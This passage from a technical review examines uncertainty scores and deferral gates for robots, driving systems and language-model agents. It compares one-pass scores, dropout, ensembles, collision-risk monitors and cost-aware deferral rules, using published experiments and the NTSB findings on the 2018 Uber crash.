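Some robot policies provide a possible score as a by-product. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves it in several small steps to an action, following a learned velocity field. If only one action $a$ fits the situation and the training paths are straight lines, the ideal velocity along the path is constant:

$$v = a - x_0$$

If several actions are plausible, the ideal velocity averages over them and changes as the path approaches one of them. The bend in the path can therefore serve as an uncertainty score, and computing it takes almost no extra time because the policy already calculates these velocities. But the bend mainly reflects variety in the policy's training demonstrations. In an unfamiliar situation, a single set of weights could produce a straight path to a wrong action.

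An early-exit network saves time by having output layers at several depths. If the first output's uncertainty is low enough, the system uses that answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next output. Overconfidence makes such a network stop too soon, so engineers can put a Laplace approximation on each output layer to make early answers less confident. This adds little computation for the same reason as last-layer Laplace-LoRA, and it also ignores uncertainty in the features below each output layer.

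Suppose the plant's 30-millisecond model has outputs after 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. If 60% of photographs stop at the first output, 25% at the second and 15% at the third, the average time is 15.5 milliseconds. The photographs that reach the third output still take the full 30 milliseconds, and they are the ones on which the network was least certain. The time saved on easy photographs could allow the same processor to serve a second belt, but the deadline for the hard ones stays the same.

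Weng and Yun's driving tests illustrate the benefit of using extra computing time selectively. Their network normally used smaller images and switched to larger ones within 5 metres of a traffic light. Under their shorter delay setting, red-light violations fell from 42 to 15 and every run finished without a collision. The rule relied on the positions of the traffic lights, which a map can supply, so the places that need more time can be identified in advance. A Bayesian gate could likewise take extra samples only where mistakes are common or serious, as long as the longest computation still meets the deadline.

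## Experiments in which uncertainty decides whether a system acts

In experiments where an uncertainty score decides whether a system acts, scores from a single forward pass often do about as well as those from dropout or ensembles. The model's accuracy, the threshold and the fallback usually matter more than the score. None of these experiments used a Bayesian version of LoRA, so they are indirect evidence about it.

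### Thirty passes or one

Gaus and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained a network to recognize activities from wearable cameras and sensors on three datasets. It was right on 63.5% of test clips in Ego4D (7 activities), 96.5% in iAssist (8 activities) and 46% in GTEA (20 activities). They computed seven uncertainty scores and set the thresholds so that every score gave the same coverage. The table gives the results on Ego4D, where two nearly identical one-pass scores share a row. The last column gives the share of clips on which each score's gate made the same decision, to act or defer, as a gate based on one-pass entropy.

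| Score | Passes | AUROC | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.666 | – |
| Gap between the two largest probabilities | 1 | 0.666 | 97.9% |
| One minus the largest probability | 1 | 0.666 | 97.8–97.9% |
| Dropout, entropy of the average | 30 | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| Dropout, variance | 30 | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Ensemble of three, entropy of the average | 3 | 0.673 | 99.5% |

The one-pass scores all come from the same set of probabilities, so their agreement was almost guaranteed. The comparisons with dropout and the ensemble are more informative. Thirty dropout passes ranked errors slightly worse than one ordinary pass, and the ensemble ranked them slightly better. On the recycling plant's 30-millisecond model, thirty passes in sequence would take 900 milliseconds, nine times the limit.

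Agreement of 98% is less reassuring for a strict gate than for a loose one. If two gates have the same coverage $\phi$ and disagree on a share $d$ of the clips, each accepts $d/2$ that the other defers. Their selective risks can then differ by at most

$$\frac{d}{2\phi}$$

With $d$ = 1.9%, the limit is 1.9 percentage points at 50% coverage and 9.5 points at 10% coverage. Gaus and colleagues report nearly identical risk–coverage curves for all seven scores, so the actual differences were probably much smaller.

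The choice of score mattered more in a study of medical images. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to mark which pixels of a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels. A gate accepted some pixels and deferred the rest to a person, based on an uncertainty score. One score was the mutual information of 30 dropout passes. The other came from test-time augmentation, which measures how much the predictions from one set of weights vary across versions of the same image, in this case the original, two mirror images and three rotations.

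Maganti tried three rules for deferral. The first applied one threshold to all images. The second deferred the same share of pixels in every image. The third multiplied the uncertainty $u$ by how close the predicted probability $p$ was to 0.5:

$$s = u\,(1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|)$$

| Score | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% | 2.65 |
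| Dropout | Same share per image | 25.0% | 42.4% | 2.65 |
| Dropout | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 10.9% | 48.8% | 2.65 |
| Augmentation | One threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% | 0.86 |
| Augmentation | Same share per image | 25.0% | 79.5% | 0.86 |
| Augmentation | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 12.1% | 55.1% | 0.86 |

With dropout, the weighted rule deferred a third as many pixels as the single threshold and reduced the error rate by almost twice as much. This fits the thyroid results, where mutual information ranked errors worse than ordinary confidence did. Closeness to 0.5 can be computed after one pass, which took 0.08 seconds, but Maganti doesn't test it alone as a score. The main comparison gives the one-pass network an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as if it had no uncertainty score.

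The advantage of augmentation over dropout is also less certain than it appears in the table. In a second set of runs, 30 dropout passes had an AUROC of 0.838 instead of 0.722 and took 1.42 seconds instead of 2.65. Ten passes had an AUROC of 0.836 and took 0.47 seconds, less time than augmentation. Augmentation still ranked errors best, with an AUROC of 0.881. An ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 0.833 and was the slowest method, at 3.90 seconds, but Maganti gives no deferral results for it. The test set had only 20 images, and dropout was applied just before the final layer, so the experiment tested a very limited kind of randomness.

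Augmentation probably did well because the network made most of its mistakes at vessel edges and on very thin vessels, where rotating the image can change the prediction. A recycling plant could rotate its photographs too, but each rotated copy would need another pass through the network. Deferring parts of an image would not help the arm, which has to pick up the whole item.

For language-model agents, *ReDAct* likewise found that one-pass scores ranked errors best. An agent based on Qwen3-80B took 2,411 steps in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and GPT-5.2 labelled each step as helpful or unhelpful. The average entropy of the tokens in the proposed action had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on sampling several answers. These samples came from one set of weights, so the comparison is only weak evidence about a posterior. The same one-pass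 scores had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the agent's written reasoning, which suggests that a system should measure uncertainty on the action itself.

### How accurate the model must be first

An uncertainty gate is unreliable when the model has learned too little. To find out how accurate the model must be, Gaus and colleagues retrained their network on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the training data, three times each. They looked for the lowest accuracy at which uncertainty correlated with error in all three runs, with little variation between them. That accuracy was about 33% on GTEA, 58% on Ego4D and 70% on iAssist. Below these levels, the correlation was weak and changed from run to run.

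These figures can't serve as general rules. They don't follow the number of classes, since they differ between Ego4D and iAssist, which have almost the same number, and three runs give only a rough measure of variation. But they point to a difficulty for Bayesian fine-tuning, whose advantage over standard LoRA is largest when labels are scarce. That is also when a model is most likely to fall below the accuracy a gate needs. A posterior might lower the accuracy needed, but Gaus and colleagues don't report separate minimum accuracies for dropout or ensembles.

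*ReDAct* reports a similar case in MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The small model, Llama4-Maverick, performed poorly, and its deferrals were spread fairly evenly over the steps, much like random ones. *ReDAct* attributes this even spread to the model being too weak at the task for its confidence to be informative. Deferring to a stronger model still doubled the success rate, presumably because the stronger model was better at almost any step.

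Even when accuracy is above the minimum, a badly placed threshold can make a gate useless. Accuracy on GTEA was 46%, well above the 33% minimum. Yet when Gaus and colleagues deleted half the frames of each clip, the error rate was 56% both with and without the gate. The rank correlation was 0.278, close to the value for Ego4D, so deferring a substantial share of the clips should have reduced the error rate. The gate was probably accepting nearly all of them.

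### Thresholds and fallbacks

On Ego4D, acting only on the most confident tenth of clips reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Replacing entropy with the gap between the two largest probabilities changed the error rate by less than half a percentage point. At the recycling plant's costs, even a 19.9% error rate would be too high, because acting on a tenth of the items would cost 0.1 × 0.199 × 20 + 0.9 = 1.3 per item, while leaving the arm switched off costs 1.

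Gaus and colleagues then connected the classifier to a simulated robot, which had to get through a narrow passage by going left, right or straight on. Recognizing activities is unrelated to steering, so they assigned the seven activities to the three directions by an arbitrary rule. A wrong direction could cause a collision, and deferral made the robot wait and incur a fixed penalty.

Loosening the threshold raised the collision rate from 7.2% to 35.2% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. With thresholds set so that the robot acted about 40% of the time, three one-pass scores and dropout entropy gave very similar collision rates. Collisions and costs were much higher in another test, where the fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting.

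The simulation therefore gives only limited support to the view that the threshold and the fallback matter more than the score. A stricter threshold prevents collisions partly by making the robot do less, whereas a better score would prevent them without losing coverage. The arbitrary rule also makes some mistakes harmless, because confusing two activities assigned to the same direction does not change the direction chosen. Each of the robot's choices was also isolated, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones.

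In *ReDAct*'s tests, the large model used as the fallback was so strong that even deferring to it at random worked well. The table shows results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The uncertainty score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the proposed action, which can be computed in one pass.

| Task | Rule | Success rate | Calls to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
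| MiniGrid | Never defer | 85.5% | 0 |
| MiniGrid | Defer at random | 93.0% | 892 |
| MiniGrid | Defer when uncertain | 95.0% | 697 |
| MiniGrid | GPT-5.2 takes every step | 99.0% | 3,820 |
| ALFWorld | Defer at random | 77.0% | 1,487 |
| ALFWorld | Defer when uncertain | 80.8% | 1,447 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.2 takes every step | 78.3% | 9,898 |

On MiniGrid, random deferral gained 7.5 points and the gate gained 9.5, although random deferral used more calls. On ALFWorld, the gate matched the large model with about 15% as many calls and cost $16 to run instead of $45. Its 3.8-point lead over random deferral is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty of the two figures. However, *ReDAct* reports an advantage over random deferral for every pair of models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

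On ALFWorld, the gate deferred to the larger model mostly late in an episode, while random deferrals were spread evenly. According to *ReDAct*, the small model becomes more uncertain as it gets further into an unsuccessful attempt. The gate may therefore have detected existing trouble more often than it prevented the first mistake. An agent searching a simulated kitchen can often recover from a mistake, but a robot that has dropped a bottle in the wrong bin can't. These tasks also had no deadline, so the agent could always wait for the larger model.

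### Gates on damaged and unfamiliar inputs

The stable error ranking on Ego4D clips with deleted frames also appeared on the other two datasets, where Gaus and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.37. These numbers are harder to compare than they look. If no two scores are equal, the rank correlation $\rho$ between score and error depends on both the AUROC and the error rate $e$:

$$\rho = (2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3e(1-e)}$$

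On iAssist, with half the frames missing, the error rate was 6.5% and the correlation $\rho$ was 0.368, which implies an AUROC of about 0.93. On Ego4D, the error rate was 39% and $\rho$ was 0.302, which implies an AUROC of about 0.68. The score ranked errors far better on iAssist, the dataset on which the network was most accurate, even though the two correlations were similar.

The gate's 11.5% error rate on Ego4D clips with missing frames is hard to explain. Average uncertainty was almost the same as on clean data (0.813 versus 0.803), so the gate should still have accepted about 80% of clips. An error rate that low is impossible at that coverage, because the 20% of clips the gate deferred would have to contain more errors than clips.

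Ranking was less stable in Maganti's tests on artificially degraded images. Slight noise and blur reduced the AUROC of dropout's score from 0.765 to 0.648, and deferring the same share of each image then lowered the error rate by only 7.9%, compared with 45.6% on clean images. On photographs from two other datasets, with different cameras and patients, the AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value, although the network marked the vessels less accurately. Maganti doesn't report how much deferral reduced errors on those datasets.

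The scores also failed to detect new kinds of activity on the other two activity datasets. When Gaus and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the activities from training, entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.42 on GTEA and 0.49 on iAssist, compared with 0.35 on Ego4D. Withholding the rarest activities on Ego4D instead raised the AUROC to 0.67, probably because those activities looked less like the familiar ones. They recommend a separate detector for new classes.

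### Scores that estimate the harm from an action

A general uncertainty score may not measure what makes an action dangerous. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* with planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for a car. To get a dropout score, they ran the planner UniAD several times with dropout on and measured the spread of the planned paths' endpoints. That spread can be large when the car could safely take either of two lanes, and small when every run produces the same path into a parked van.

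Their own monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network that takes the planner's internal features as input and predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision. The better of its two versions also uses the distance between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. They compared both versions with a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps any predicted one.

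The first test used nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. The second used NeuroNCAP, which simulates dangerous situations, and here the researchers also let some of the scores trigger the brakes. The last column gives the average collision rate across three types of situation.

| Score | AUROC, recordings | AUROC, simulator | Collisions with braking |
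|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Overlap rule | 0.79 | 0.80 | 33.3% |
| Overlap rule with five planners | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| RiskMonitor, features only | 0.82 | 0.78 | 26.5% |
| RiskMonitor, features and distances | 0.90 | 0.87 | 23.7% |

Dropout was no better than chance in the simulator. Training five UniAD planners and combining their votes on the overlap rule raised AUROC by only 3 points. When the planner was VAD, the rule worked slightly better with one than with five.

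This comparison favours RiskMonitor because, unlike dropout, it was trained on examples of collisions. Dropout was also applied only in the part of the network that produces the plan. But a team that can collect labelled failures can train such a monitor without changing its main model. The monitor needs only one pass through the planner, so it is an alternative to a posterior when time is short. It resembles the error predictors that Rabanser and Papernot trained for image classifiers, except that it predicts a particular kind of harm.

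The benefit of braking depended on the situation. With the better version of RiskMonitor, the collision rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles and from 70.0% to 14.8% for vehicles coming from the side. For vehicles approaching head-on, it fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%, and the version without distances did better, at 43.6%. A car approaching at speed leaves little time to brake, so even a correct warning may come too late.

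False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a monitor on a road. Every situation in the simulator is dangerous, so needless braking has no downside there. On the recordings, Xiong and colleagues found that a threshold giving one false alarm every two minutes detected only 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. A threshold giving one every 30 seconds detected 71% to 84%. They don't claim that the system is ready for real roads, and they note that 50 minutes of recordings is far too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

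RiskMonitor also depends on what the planner detects. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the features-only version caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. An adapter's posterior would have a similar limit.

### Uncertainty that can change the plan

Some uncertainty makes no difference to what a system should do. A car may be unsure how far away a parked lorry is, but if the lorry is on the other side of a barrier, the best path is the same whatever the distance. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMA, a driving system built around this idea. A small model on board drives the car, and SIGMA must decide when to call a large vision-language model in a data centre, which can provide better information about the scene after a delay.

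SIGMA's onboard detector predicts a position for each obstacle together with a variance. The planner starts from a cautious scene in which uncertain obstacles take up extra space, and finds the path with the lowest cost, $J_{\text{base}}$. The system then draws possible positions $\xi$ for the obstacles and solves the planning problem again for each draw. The expected planning gain is the average relative saving:

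$$\text{EPG} = E_\xi\left[\frac{J_{\text{base}} - J(\xi)}{J_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

Suppose the cautious path around a box has a score of 10, where lower is better. In half of the draws the box lies outside the lane and the score falls to 6, a reduction of 40%. In the other half it stays at 10. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For the lorry behind the barrier, the expected gain is zero, however uncertain the lorry's position is. The system calls the large model only if the gain, minus penalties for the call and the delay, exceeds a threshold and the reply is expected to arrive before the deadline. The onboard model keeps control of the car in the meantime.

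In the driving simulator CARLA, SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary calls than a system that called the large model at fixed intervals. Its rate of successful trips was over 6% higher, and with moving obstacles it finished up to 26.2% sooner. The fixed-interval system didn't use uncertainty, so these figures don't separate the benefit of estimating the planning gain from the benefit of using any uncertainty score.

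The idea is still promising for latency-critical systems because it uses time only where an answer could change the action. It also makes precise the earlier condition that deferral should reduce expected loss. Chen and colleagues assume that the large model is more accurate whenever it answers in time. The calculation also considers only scenes to which the onboard detector assigns some probability, so if the detector confidently misses an obstacle, resolving its other uncertainties won't reveal it. The estimates also take computing time, since every draw requires another run of the planner.

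SIGMA needs no posterior over weights because its variances come from one pass of the detector. A Bayesian adapter could supply the possible scenes instead, one per posterior sample. The gate would then compare the best plan for each scene and ignore differences between scenes that don't change the plan.

### A robot that asks before it grasps

The most favourable evidence from a physical robot comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*. They gave a one-armed, wheeled Fetch robot instructions such as "pick all medical objects". A vision-language model proposed which objects matched. The robot could grasp an object, move one out of the way, ask an open question or ask a person to confirm a particular object.

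The uncertainty came from outside the vision-language model. For each new object, the method looked up similar cases in a set of labelled examples and counted how often the model had been right on them, giving closer matches more weight. In simplified form, if the weights of the cases where it was right add up to $k$ and those of all cases to $n$, the probability that it is right has a beta distribution:

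$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(a_0 + k,\; b_0 + n - k)$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ set the prior and add up to 1. Take $a_0 = b_0 = 0.5$. With $n = 20$ and $k = 18$, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.07. For an unfamiliar object with hardly any similar examples, say $n = 0.2$ and $k = 0.18$, the mean falls to 0.57 and the standard deviation rises to 0.33. Epistemic uncertainty therefore rises when similar examples are scarce, even if the vision-language model is confident. This only works if the measure of similarity can distinguish new objects from familiar ones.

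One of the robot's policies used explicit rewards: 5 points for grasping a correct object, −5 for a wrong one and −2 for each question. For a single object that matches with probability $p$, the expected reward is $10p - 5$ for grasping it at once, $5p - 2$ for asking for confirmation first, and 0 for leaving it. Asking is therefore best when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The full policy plans up to three steps ahead and accounts for which objects might be hiding others.

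In 70 trials, the versions with explicit uncertainty succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1 deciding alone. Giving GPT-5.1 the same object detection as the robot's other policies did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong object, and few came from detection or grasping. GPT-5.1 tended to settle on one interpretation of the instruction and choose an object before gathering enough information.

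The results are encouraging, but the trials covered only ten scenes with seven objects each. Results within a scene are probably related, so the evidence is weaker than 70 independent trials would provide. The successful policies also followed an explicit rule for when to ask, so the policies differed in more than their uncertainty estimates. In a separate simulated test, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which objects to ask about. Their uncertainty estimates gave better results than the vision-language model's stated confidence for every number of questions tested.

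The robot could wait for an answer, but a recycling arm with 100 milliseconds to act can't. The uncertainty estimate might still suit the arm, since searching a set of labelled examples can be fast and doesn't require further passes through the main model.

### A fixed delay before braking

All of these systems ran in simulators, in laboratories or on stored data. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board described in its 2019 report how the driving software responded to her.

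The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it didn't recognize that she was steadily crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.

Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second after such a detection. The delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. At about 40 miles an hour, the car travels roughly 18 metres in that second. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the Board found that this failure to watch the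 road was the probable cause of the crash.

The system used a fixed delay rather than comparing a posterior's uncertainty with a threshold, so it was not a Bayesian gate, but its design involved the same trade-off between false alarms and late action. The repeated changes of class were a sign of uncertainty, and they began several seconds before the impact, when slowing down would still have helped. Instead, the car kept its speed during the delay, and the fallback relied on an operator who was not watching. Unlike a recycling arm, which stays still while it waits, a car keeps moving towards the hazard.
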